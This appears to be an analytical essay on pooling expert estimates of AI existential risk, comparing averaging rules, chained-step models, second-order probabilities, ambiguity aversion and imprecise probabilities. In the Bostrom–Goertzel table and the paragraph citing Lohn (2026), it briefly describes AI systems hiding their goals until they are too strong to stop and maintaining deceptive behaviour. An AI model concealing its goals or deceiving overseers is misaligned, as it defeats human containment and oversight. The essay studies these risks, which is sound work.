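One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same figure whether an analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence, provided the experts agree on how strong that evidence is. Suppose both experts, at 1% and 10%, agree that some discovery is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Their estimates rise to 8.3% and 50%, and the pooled figure is 23% in either order. With arithmetic means, updating first gives 29% and pooling first gives 34%.

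That is less of an advantage than it seems. If only one of the experts is right, the discovery is also evidence about which one, because the 10% expert considered it more likely. Suppose the discovery has a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The 10% expert's weight should then rise from 50% to 62.5%. With the new weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated estimates is 34%, which matches the other calculation. The inconsistency came from keeping the weights equal after evidence that favours one expert.

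The geometric mean is better supported when extreme answers tend to come from better-informed people. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who all follow the same changing probability but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more, and on average their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives these forecasters more influence, and it did better across a wide range of settings.

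The geometric mean of odds has also done modestly better on past forecasts. In a test on 847 resolved Metaculus questions that gave more weight to recent forecasts, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The test used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it can't show whether the geometric mean also works for a group whose estimates of extinction risk run from one in a million to 60%.

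We can't tell from the numbers alone which average is right. Suppose nine people put a probability at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, so that the arithmetic mean is about 1%. If they are estimating the chance that a random lottery ticket wins, the tenth person is badly wrong and 1% is absurdly high. In another commenter's example, they are estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine assume the sequence is random, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, so even 1% is too low.

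The choice also depends on whether the experts report a distribution or a single prediction. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same opinions about a coin, watch different tosses, and share only their conclusions. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in 100 others. An arithmetic average of their distributions over the coin's bias has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although half of the 200 tosses were heads. A geometric average has a single peak at 50%, but it is the distribution someone would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it uses only half of the evidence.

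However, Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that this geometric average can give the same prediction for the next toss as the arithmetic mean of the two people's predictions. The match is exact if their samples are the same size and their starting opinions are beta distributions, a common family of curves. Suppose two people consider every bias equally likely at first, then see 1 and 10 heads in separate sets of 100 tosses. They would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2.0% and 10.8%. The arithmetic mean of these is 6.4%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.7%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 5.9%, closer to the arithmetic mean.

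Experts on existential risk have no such tosses to count, so an analyst has to judge why they differ. The arithmetic mean fits a dispute between incompatible theories, which fairly describes the one between the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration. The geometric mean fits a group that shares a broad view of the problem, if its most extreme members are also the best informed. Nobody has shown that people who put the risk from AI at one in a million are the best informed.

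An analyst who prefers the geometric mean still has no particular reason to choose 1.6%. The geometric mean of the respondents' direct estimates is 23.2%. Taking the geometric mean of their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 18.7%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the opinions of 5,000 imaginary people, most of whom hold a combination of answers that no respondent gave. Bates told critics that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the spread of results mattered more than either average.

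### Does a chain of steps bias the estimate?

Several readers objected to the model itself because catastrophe might come by another route and because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith had already acknowledged both problems. Six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, so hesitant respondents could produce a low product even if they don't believe the risk is low.

Bates's survey contains some evidence that it does. The geometric mean of odds is 23.2% for the respondents' direct estimates but 2.3% for the products of their own six answers. The risk therefore seems ten times smaller when it is calculated from the same people's answers to the six questions. Some may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind when they gave an overall estimate, and others may not have fully assumed, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones had happened. A few very low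 products could also account for much of the gap.

Bates replied that multiplying probabilities is not a bias if catastrophe requires every step, and that critics who believe in other routes should publish a model of them. A search of two forums where people discuss AI risk had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. Bates also merged some steps, leaving four. Fewer simulated worlds then had a very low risk, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

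The shorter chain doesn't answer the objection, because it still has only one route and every step must happen. Bates accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the chance of something going badly wrong after the invention of AI is substantially higher than 1.6%. The revised essay limits its claim to one kind of catastrophe, in which an out-of-control AI permanently takes power from humanity.

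The model also assumes only one AGI, a limitation Bates pointed out in the original essay. Containing the first AGI doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next. If ten AGIs each posed an independent 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%. Real systems would share designs and safeguards, so their risks would not be independent, but a model of a single AGI leaves out how risk accumulates across several.

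Martin and colleagues treat the choice between the two framings as itself uncertain. One argument against treating catastrophe as the default is that humanity has survived earlier threats without a complete plan. In favor of that default, they cite Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, who expects many groups to work on AGI and thinks any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Survival would then require a series of things to go right.

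An analyst who can't decide between the framings can give each a weight. Suppose a model with a chain of steps gives a risk of 5%, and a model in which several safeguards must all hold gives 60%. With equal weights, the overall risk is 32.5%, and every ten percentage points of weight moved from one model to the other changes it by 5.5 points. Widening the distributions inside either model would leave the 32.5% unchanged, provided their means stay fixed and the draws are independent.

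## If only the average probability matters for a bet, what is the second layer for?

Suppose someone thinks the right probability of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. They can take a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The average of the two probabilities is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5. It is worth the same to someone who thinks 24% and 26% equally likely, or to someone who says 25% without considering a second layer, because its value depends only on the average probability.

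Savage (1972) observes in *Foundations of Statistics* that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that when their opinions conflict they give up the unsure ones. A second layer of probabilities looks like a good way to record this difference, but it doesn't change how a person bets. An uncertain probability has an average, which Savage calls its composite probability, and a person whose composite probability is 25% will bet just like a person who simply says 25%, so "nothing would have been accomplished". Adding a third layer to express doubt about the second doesn't help, because the layers together still have an average and there is no natural place to stop adding them.

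The decision analyst Howard (1988) reaches the same conclusion in *Uncertainty about Probability*. He treats the uncertain quantity as a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as their probability if they learned it. To be consistent, the person must use the mean of that number's distribution for a single event, and for any decision they must make without further information. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin and colleagues also accept that a person who has to decide can replace the whole distribution with its mean.

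Official guidance on risk assessment, in fields from terrorism to health, nevertheless urges analysts to describe their uncertainty about probabilities. According to *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, doing so often has no value, and it isn't worthwhile when people must take final action on the information they have now.

The objection is right about bets like the one above, because their value rises in a straight line with the probability. Each extra percentage point adds $1, so averaging the probabilities first gives the same answer as averaging the values afterwards. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, show that the second layer can affect a decision when the expected result does not change in a straight line with the probability. Anyone defending the layer therefore has to find decisions of that kind.

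### Finding out before acting

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a safeguard that costs 10 would prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. At an average risk of 25%, someone who must act now buys it and pays 10. Someone who can investigate first may do better:

| Expected cost | Risk is 1% or 49% | Risk is 24% or 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 10 | 10 |
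| Learn the right probability first | 5.5 | 10 |
| Learn first whether the catastrophe is coming | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the risk turns out to be 1%, going without the safeguard is cheaper, with an expected loss of 1. If it turns out to be 49%, buying the safeguard for 10 is still better. The average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, so learning the right probability saves 4.5 on average. Learning whether it is 24% or 26% saves nothing, because the safeguard is worth buying either way. The bottom row illustrates Howard's result that knowing whether the event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing the definitive number.

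After an investigation, the cost is 100 times the probability, up to a maximum of 10. A graph of cost against probability therefore bends at 10%, and the information has value only if the distribution extends to both sides of the bend. A distribution split between 11% and 39% is also wide and also averages 25%, but learning which figure is right would save nothing, because the cost is 10 either way.

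Investigations can be wrong, which quickly reduces their value. Suppose a study reports whether the risk is 1% or 49% and is right 80% of the time. After a reassuring report, the estimated risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 49% = 10.6%, so the safeguard is still worth buying and the study saves nothing. If the study is right 90% of the time, a reassuring report lowers the estimate to 5.8%, and the study saves 2.1 on average.

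Assuming one of the three experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60% is right, finding out which would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 7. All of the saving comes from the possibility that the 1% expert is right. But the disagreement doesn't show that any study could determine who is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the most useful question was whether evaluators will find certain dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. Whatever the answer, the median sceptic would stay near 0.2% and the median concerned participant above 19%, so neither would change their mind about a safeguard that costs a tenth of the loss.

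At a price of 25, the answer would help the concerned participant. Their current estimate of 22.9% is just too low to justify buying the safeguard, and a finding of that kind would raise it above 25%. By their own probabilities, waiting for the answer would reduce their expected cost from 22.9 to about 21.2, provided the safeguard is still available in 2030. So the value of information depends on the decision and the date as well as on the width of the distribution.

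### The same unknown risk, many times over

Now suppose that the risk is either 1% or 49% per period, and that the same unknown figure applies in each of the ten periods humanity has to survive. If the figure is 1%, the chance of surviving all ten is 90%. If it is 49%, the chance is about 0.1%. The average of these two chances is 45%. Replacing the distribution with its mean, a 25% risk per period, would instead give 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

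The chance of surviving two periods depends only on the mean and variance of p. It is (1 − m)² + variance of p, where m is the average risk, which here gives 0.5625 + 0.0576 = 62%. For three periods, it also depends on how lopsided the distribution is. Howard gives the general rule that the probabilities for n such trials depend on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ.

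Survival is more likely than the mean suggests because every safe period is evidence for the lower figure. The estimated risk for the next period falls from 25% to 17% after one safe period, and to 2.7% after five. A failure raises the estimate. Howard applies this to nuclear power, where an accident at one plant should raise the estimated risk at similar plants, even if the accident did not physically affect them. If a group of plants shared an unknown risk of 1% or 49%, one accident would raise the estimate for the next plant from 25% to 48%.

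Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, distinguishes two situations that the same second-order distribution could describe. In a cave full of urns, each with its own proportion of coloured balls, someone might pick a new urn at random for every draw, or pick one at the start and keep using it. The two are equivalent for a single draw, but over many draws only the person who keeps the same urn needs the full distribution. If the risk switched at random between 1% and 49% in each period, the chance of surviving ten periods would be 6%, the same as with a constant 25% risk.

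Myers illustrates this with a computer program that applies a rule 100 times, scoring +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If the rule is equally likely to have a success rate of 25% or 75%, the average score is zero, as it is for a rule known to work half the time. But the uncertain rule usually ends up near −50 or +50. If a score below −30 is a disaster, the chance of disaster is about 49% with the uncertain rule and 0.1% with the known one. Myers concludes that people should tend to avoid uncertain options when they are in a good position and seek them out when they are in a bad one. Someone who needs at least +32 to survive would be far better off with the uncertain rule.

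The risk from AI may resemble one urn or many, depending on its source. If the main unknown is how hard it is to control any highly capable AI, the same answer will apply to each new generation of systems, so safe years will be reassuring. If the danger depends on who builds the next system and how, each generation is closer to a draw from a new urn. The risk may also change as systems become more capable, in which case ten safe years with weak systems would reveal little about strong ones.

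### Actions that work only in some worlds

When a reader told Bates that the layers collapse into a single probability, Bates replied with an example about a house. A realtor warns a buyer that the wiring in the neighbourhood is unreliable, so the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder explains that one electrician, Smith, did terrible work. The annual risk is 50% for houses Smith wired and 1% for the rest. The average is 10% if there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired this house. The buyer should find out who did it, then rewire or sell if it was Smith, and skip expensive insurance if it wasn't.

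Much of this is the value of finding out before acting. But the benefit of rewiring also depends on the source of the risk. Rewiring reduces the annual risk from 50% to about 1% in a house that Smith wired, and does nothing elsewhere. If every house instead had a 10% risk from lightning, rewiring would not help anyone. The average risk is 10% in both neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show what rewiring would achieve.

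Another commenter pointed out that there are many ways to divide a 10% risk into "worlds", and that the right division depends on what an action can change. The commenter gave three ways to draw a dangerous ball from a set of urns, each with an overall probability of 10%. The table adds two hypothetical interventions, one that halves the odds of catastrophe within each world and one that halves the chance of being in the worse world.

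| How the 10% divides | Reduction from halving the odds within each world | Reduction from halving the chance of the worse world |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 4.7 points | 0.05 points |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1% with a 90% chance, 99.1% with a 10% chance | 0.1 points | 5.0 points |

In the bottom row, humanity is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed. Safety work that only changes the odds within each world would be futile there, but work that helps determine which world we are in would be more valuable than anywhere else in the table.

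We can't tell from the experts' probabilities which kind of work is possible. In an example from the same commenter, three-quarters of experts are nearly certain that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and the rest are nearly certain that it isn't. The answer may be a fact about the technology that nobody can change. Or it may depend on who can build advanced AI, because well-funded organisations with safety teams would find it easy to make their systems safe and everyone else would find it almost impossible. In that case, a policy that limits who can build such systems could move humanity into the safer world. The survey answers might be the same in either case.

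### Preferring known odds

The remaining reply is that people need not treat a well-supported 25% and a doubtful 25% alike. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for black can explain both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. These people seem to prefer bets with known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in 1961.

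Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give a formula that keeps the two layers apart. The value of an option f is:

V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [u(f)] ) ]

Here π is one of the probability distributions the decision maker takes seriously, such as one expert's view, and u measures how good each outcome is. The inner average, E_π, gives the option's expected value if that expert is right. The function φ transforms this value, and the outer average, E_μ, combines the results using the weight μ that the decision maker gives each expert. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters. If φ is concave, so that each further improvement in expected value counts for less than the last, the decision maker is averse to ambiguity.

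Klibanoff and colleagues derive a particular form for someone whose aversion stays constant, φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means greater aversion. Suppose that a catastrophe counts as −100 and survival as 0. The three experts then imply expected values of −1, −10 and −60. With equal weights, the decision maker treats the experts' disagreement as equivalent to these known risks:

| Aversion to ambiguity (α) | Equivalent known risk |
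|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| 0.01 | 27.2% |
| 0.05 | 40.6% |
| 0.2 | 54.5% |
| Without limit | 60% |

With α at 0.05, this person would pay up to 40.6 for a safeguard that prevents the loss, compared with 23.7 for someone who uses the average. If the risk were either 24% or 26%, the same α would raise the price only from 25 to 25.03. As α grows without bound, the decision maker approaches considering only the most pessimistic expert, so in that limit a fourth expert who said 99% would raise the equivalent risk from 60% to 99%.

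Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, apply the formula to conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Each published estimate is a probability distribution from a different model or data set, and the weights on the models are largely a matter of judgement. To choose how far to cut emissions, an ambiguity-averse planner effectively replaces the original weight p_m on model m with a new one:

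new weight on m = φ′(EU_m) p_m / sum of φ′(EU_n) p_n over all models n

EU_m is the expected value of the policy under model m, and φ′ is the slope of φ. The slope is steepest where the expected value is lowest, so pessimistic models gain weight. For the three experts, with α = 0.05 and no safeguard in place, the weight on the expert who estimates a 60% risk would rise from 33% to 88% when the planner evaluates a small reduction in risk.

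Millner and colleagues then put the conflicting estimates into DICE, an established model of the climate and the economy. The value of cutting emissions increased with ambiguity aversion. The effect was small if damage rises slowly with temperature, but very large if damage rises steeply at high temperatures. The analogy with existential risk is fairly close, since the most pessimistic experts on existential risk also expect a far greater loss than the others do.

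But ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour caution. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) note in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, an earlier version of their work, that it can lead to more or less abatement depending on the details. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* describes a study in which aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or economic damage increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement reduces it. If experts disagreed about whether a safeguard against AI would backfire, ambiguity aversion could count against the safeguard even though it also makes the risk look larger.

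The case for distinguishing probabilities by their quality is strongest where nobody can test the models. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, contrast climate economics with election forecasting. A forecaster can weight opinion polls by their past accuracy and get a combined probability that is better than any single poll. Models of the economy over the next century have no comparable record, and their assumptions overlap in ways nobody can disentangle. If they were combined anyway, the resulting distribution would look just like one from a well-tested model, and the decision maker could not respond to the difference in quality. Estimates of extinction risk have even less of a record than these economic models.

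*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* reports an experiment in which a non-negligible proportion of climate scientists made choices about climate sensitivity that no set of ordinary probabilities could explain. This is a reason to doubt that a single probability given in a survey captures all of an expert's uncertainty, though it doesn't show that the scientists chose well.

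A serious objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can lead people to contradict their own plans. Suppose someone has the usual preferences about the urn, and a referee draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. Whichever pair of bets the person started with, the choice is now between red and black. Preferring red contradicts their earlier preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and preferring black contradicts their earlier preference for red over black.

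This can cost them money. Suppose they would choose red after the announcement, and they start with the bet on "red or yellow". They pay a small fee to exchange it for "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets pay the same and they have wasted the fee. If it isn't, they pay another fee to switch back. Either way, they would have been better off keeping the original bet.

They could avoid the loss by sticking to their plan, but then their choice between red and black would depend on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow, even though they know it isn't. They could also foresee the problem and decline the first exchange, but that means giving up an option they prefer because they don't trust their later self. Theorists have found conditions under which the worst-case version of ambiguity aversion stays consistent, but these conditions hold only for a fixed schedule of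 future information. This seriously limits their use in AI policy, where officials will revise decisions as evidence arrives and can't know in advance what it will be.

One can also refuse to rank the options when the experts disagree. Heal and Millner describe a rule by the economist Truman Bewley under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every plausible distribution. If the safeguard costs 10, it is worth buying on the 60% expert's estimate but not on the 1% expert's, so the rule leaves buying and not buying unranked. Heal and Millner object that the rule would leave two options unranked even if 999 out of 1,000 distributions favored the same one.

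### What are the inner probabilities?

These replies require different kinds of probability in the inner layer. The probabilities could be opinions, those a person would hold after learning certain facts, or objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone believes, such as an atom's chance of decaying within an hour.

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Haim Gaifman, who both developed accounts of higher-order probability in the 1980s, used a principle that connects the layers:

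P(A, given that q(A) = x) = x

P is the person's present probability and q is the uncertain one. If the person learned that q gives the event A a probability of 60%, they would adopt 60% themselves. This makes sense if q is an objective chance or the opinion of someone they trust completely. Gaifman allowed that someone to be their own better-informed future self. Howard's definitive number has the same property by definition.

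Averaging both sides of the equation over the possible values of x shows that P(A) must equal the average of q(A). So the principle that gives the second layer a clear meaning also collapses it into a single average. The principle fails for ordinary opinions, because an analyst who hears an expert say 60% doesn't have to agree. The analyst therefore doesn't have to adopt the experts' average of 23.7% either, and has to justify whatever pooling rule they use.

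Finding out more before acting can be valuable even without objective chances. A person only needs to identify facts that someone could discover and say how probable the catastrophe would be given each one. Mosleh and Bier show that this kind of uncertainty fits the standard theory of subjective probability. They find that another kind, which comes from people's inability to state their beliefs precisely, conflicts with the theory's axioms as they stand. Savage had acknowledged this difficulty. The theory implies that a person can state their probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, and nobody can. Carlsmith's estimate, which drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood, seems to involve at least some of this imprecision. Assuming that research could resolve the whole range would exaggerate the value of research.

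Savage describes a result of de Finetti's that removes the apparent need for a fixed but unknown chance in cases of repeated exposure. Suppose a person judges that, in a long series of similar events, only the number of failures matters and not their order. Their probabilities for the series are then the same as if there were an unknown chance with some distribution, and that distribution approximates their beliefs about how often failures will occur in the long run. The reply still requires a series of events that the person considers alike in this way, and periods of AI development may not qualify because the systems keep changing.

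The second layer has to contain the most information when an intervention works only in some worlds, because the analyst must say what makes those worlds differ from the others and whether anyone can influence it. Survey answers can't provide this information, however many experts take part.

Klibanoff and colleagues' formula requires much less. In one of their examples, a manager hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has some idea of how far to trust each. Those probabilities and the manager's weights are enough to apply the formula. But the theory behind it assumes that the manager could bet on which expert is right, and no one could ever settle such a bet about extinction. The size of the adjustment also comes from the manager's preference for known odds, so it is not evidence that the risk is higher than the average probability.

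A planner who accepts ambiguity aversion could use MTAIR's fitted curve with this formula, but would first have to decide how much to trust the different views, because the curve records opinions. A planner who wants to know what research is worth would first have to work out which factual questions divide the expert who says 1% from the one who says 60%, and whether anyone can answer them before the decision is due.

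## Can expert disagreement be shown without a second-order distribution?

A second-order distribution needs a weight for every expert, and the average risk depends heavily on those weights. An analyst who sees no good grounds for choosing weights may prefer to show the disagreement without them.

### Keeping the experts apart

The simplest way to show disagreement is to run a risk model once for each expert and report every result. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did this in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* for Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who have both written at length about AI far more capable than humans. The paper's model has six conditions that must all hold for such an AI to cause a global catastrophe. Baum and colleagues set three of the probabilities to 1, because the disagreement did not concern them, and estimated the other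 three from the two men's published arguments.

| Condition | Bostrom's argument | Goertzel's argument | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | An AI may hide its goals until it is too strong to stop | An AI will reveal bad goals before it can lie well | 60% | 50% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | Human values are very hard to teach | They are harder than most concepts, but an AI can learn them | 90% | 40% |
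| The AI does not develop safe goals itself | An AI will protect the goals it already has | Superintelligent minds may converge on the same values | 95% | 50% |
| All three | | | 51% | 10% |

The overall estimates differ by a factor of about five. Containment contributes a factor of only 1.2, human goal-setting 2.25, and the AI's own goals 1.9. Settling the argument about containment would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

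Baum and colleagues also combined the two views, using their own judgement of each argument. They gave Bostrom's position a weight of 10% on containment, 30% on human goal-setting and 90% on the AI's own goals, which produced a risk of 25%. Equal weights on every condition produced 26%. These weights are in effect a second layer. They let an analyst side with Goertzel on one question and Bostrom on another, but they also break up each person's views. A simple average of the two overall estimates, which keeps each person's views together, is 31%.

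Bostrom's containment argument was given a low weight partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites evidence that models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. This weakens that reason, although researchers did notice the deception, as Goertzel would expect. But raising the weight on Bostrom's argument from 10% to 90% would raise the combined risk only from 25% to 29%, because the two containment figures are so close.

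Baum and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers with little effort and expected to revise them heavily. They thought the 25% was probably too high because one of the probabilities they had set to 1, the chance that anyone builds a self-improving AI, should be much lower. Both experts could also be wrong, in which case the risk could be almost anything.

Separate results are most useful when a policy affects several conditions at once. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment more likely to succeed, but may also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Suppose strict confinement lowers the first probability in the table by six percentage points and raises the second by eight. The risk would then fall from 51.3% to 50.3% using Bostrom's figures but rise from 10% to 10.6% using Goertzel's. The experts would disagree about whether to confine the AI, and a planner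 could not learn this from their overall estimates.

Analysing the three invented experts in this way requires a probability from each of them at every step, and some people, including three of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, can't or won't answer in that form. Evidence can change each expert's figures, but without weights on the experts, a planner can't use it to rely more on one than on another. The separate results also leave many decisions open. If a safeguard would prevent a loss of 100, all three experts would buy it at a price below 1 and none would buy it above 60. At any price in between, the planner has to choose whom to follow.

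### Reporting a range

An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities used in place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. For the three experts, an analyst would report a risk of "1% to 60%" and take no position on which part of the range is more likely to be right.

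Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, defends reporting experts' estimates separately, using the example of two equally reliable doctors who give a treatment a 30% and a 90% chance of reducing symptoms. Reporting only their average, 60%, would suggest that the evidence favours the treatment, even though the doctors disagree about whether it does. Reporting both figures avoids overstating the evidence.

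Defenders of imprecise probability make a similar objection to a precise second layer. An analyst who gives each of the three experts a weight of one third must accept odds of exactly two to one against the 60% expert being right as fair, but nobody has evidence that supports one third over 20% or 50%. Defenders also want to distinguish a well-tested coin from an untested one, which they can do by assigning heads a probability of 50% for the tested coin and a range from 0% to 100% for the untested one.

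A second-order distribution can also distinguish the coins, but the difference disappears once a person averages over the second layer to make a decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The width of a range is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence, because two well-informed witnesses who contradict each other produce a wide range despite plenty of evidence.

The range also has precise ends, and one can ask why it starts at 1% and not at 0.9%. If weak evidence rules out a precise probability, it may also rule out a precise range, and then a precise set of ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires. A supporter of second-order distributions could use the same argument to defend stopping at the second order.

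#### Choosing with a range

A range doesn't determine a decision without a rule for choosing. Under one cautious rule, maximin expected utility, a planner works out each option's expected result at every probability in the range and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. Without the safeguard, the worst expected loss is 60, so the planner will pay up to 60 for it.

The most pessimistic expert alone determines that figure, as with unlimited aversion to ambiguity. If 99 experts said 1% and one said 99%, the planner would pay up to 99. Published estimates of the risk from AI run from effectively zero to 99%, so the range is close to useless in practice. The analyst could exclude unreliable experts, or use a model by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that attaches an index of reliability to each probability. Both options require the kind of judgement about experts that the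 range was meant to avoid.

The rule can also lead someone to turn down a certain gain. Suppose nothing is known about a coin, so its probability of heads could be anything. One bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and a second bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone has a worst expected result of −10, so someone following the rule refuses both. Together they guarantee a gain of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used an example like this to argue against imprecise probabilities. Someone who considers both bets in advance would accept them, but policymakers often have to decide on one measure before they know what the next will be.

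#### Learning with a range

New evidence changes every probability in a range. If all three experts agree that a discovery is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, their estimates become 8%, 50% and 93%. The range moves up and widens from 59 percentage points to 85. Its width in log-odds stays the same, because the evidence shifts every expert's log-odds by the same amount.

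A range from 0% to 100% never changes in response to evidence. Bayes' theorem leaves 0% and 100% where they are, and any probability in between can be reached from some other starting point in the range. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids this problem. For example, a range from 1% to 99% would become 99% to almost 100% after evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. But some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered exactly zero, and no evidence could raise the lower limit of a range that includes their answers.

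New information can even replace a precise probability with a range. Imagine that someone who knows the future writes the true statement, "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then hides which side is which. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If "catastrophe" is showing after the toss, the coin landed heads if and only if there will be a catastrophe, so the chance of heads is now 1% to 60%. If "no catastrophe" is showing, it is 40% to 99%. An observer knows before the toss that either result will make their probability of heads less precise. Philosophers call this dilation, and some regard it as a sign that the theory is wrong. Others reply that each member of the committee is reasoning correctly, and that the members draw different conclusions from the same toss.

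An analyst can build the range from experts' existing estimates without asking them more questions. An expert who gives a personal range must state a lower and an upper limit, which are hard to score. Forecasting tournaments reward honest answers by using strictly proper scores, which always give an honest report a better expected score than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no numerical score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper.

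### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes another way to express ignorance in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn illustrates it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. One of the three sides seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

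In this theory, Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N).

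To get these numbers, an analyst would also ask each expert how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers could show that the experts disagree about less than it seems. Lohn gives an example based on the adversarial collaboration, in which the concerned group's initial estimate was 250 times the sceptics'.

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
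|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, and would disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the participants these questions, so the example shows only what they might have thought. The result also depends on how one converts ignorance into probability. Lohn's formula divides ignorance between the two outcomes in the same ratio as the evidence. Dividing it equally would instead give the sceptics a 25% probability of catastrophe and the concerned group 50%.

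#### Combining the three experts

When experts give only a probability of catastrophe, an analyst has to decide how to interpret the remaining probability. The expert who says 10% may be 90% certain that there will be no catastrophe, or may not know. Suppose first that all three experts assign the remaining probability to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, the original way to combine such views, multiplies their numbers, which gives 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0006 for catastrophe and 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.3564 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.643 is conflict, from combinations in which the experts contradict one another. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the two products so that they sum to 1. The Belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.0006/0.357, or 0.17%.

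This is lower than any of the three estimates because the rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence. It effectively starts at 50% and counts both the 1% and the 10% as evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule multiplies the same numbers but counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn recommends a third method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This method takes the geometric average of each of the three numbers across the experts, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

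An analyst can also allow for unreliable experts. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the Belief in guilt is 80%, but the Belief in innocence is zero, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence either way. Lohn multiplies an expert's C and N by the expert's reliability and counts the rest as ignorance. With a reliability of 30%, the figure in one of Lohn's examples, the 10% expert's C becomes 0.03, N becomes 0.27, and ignorance becomes 0.7.

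| Treatment of the three experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 64% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.06% | 64% |
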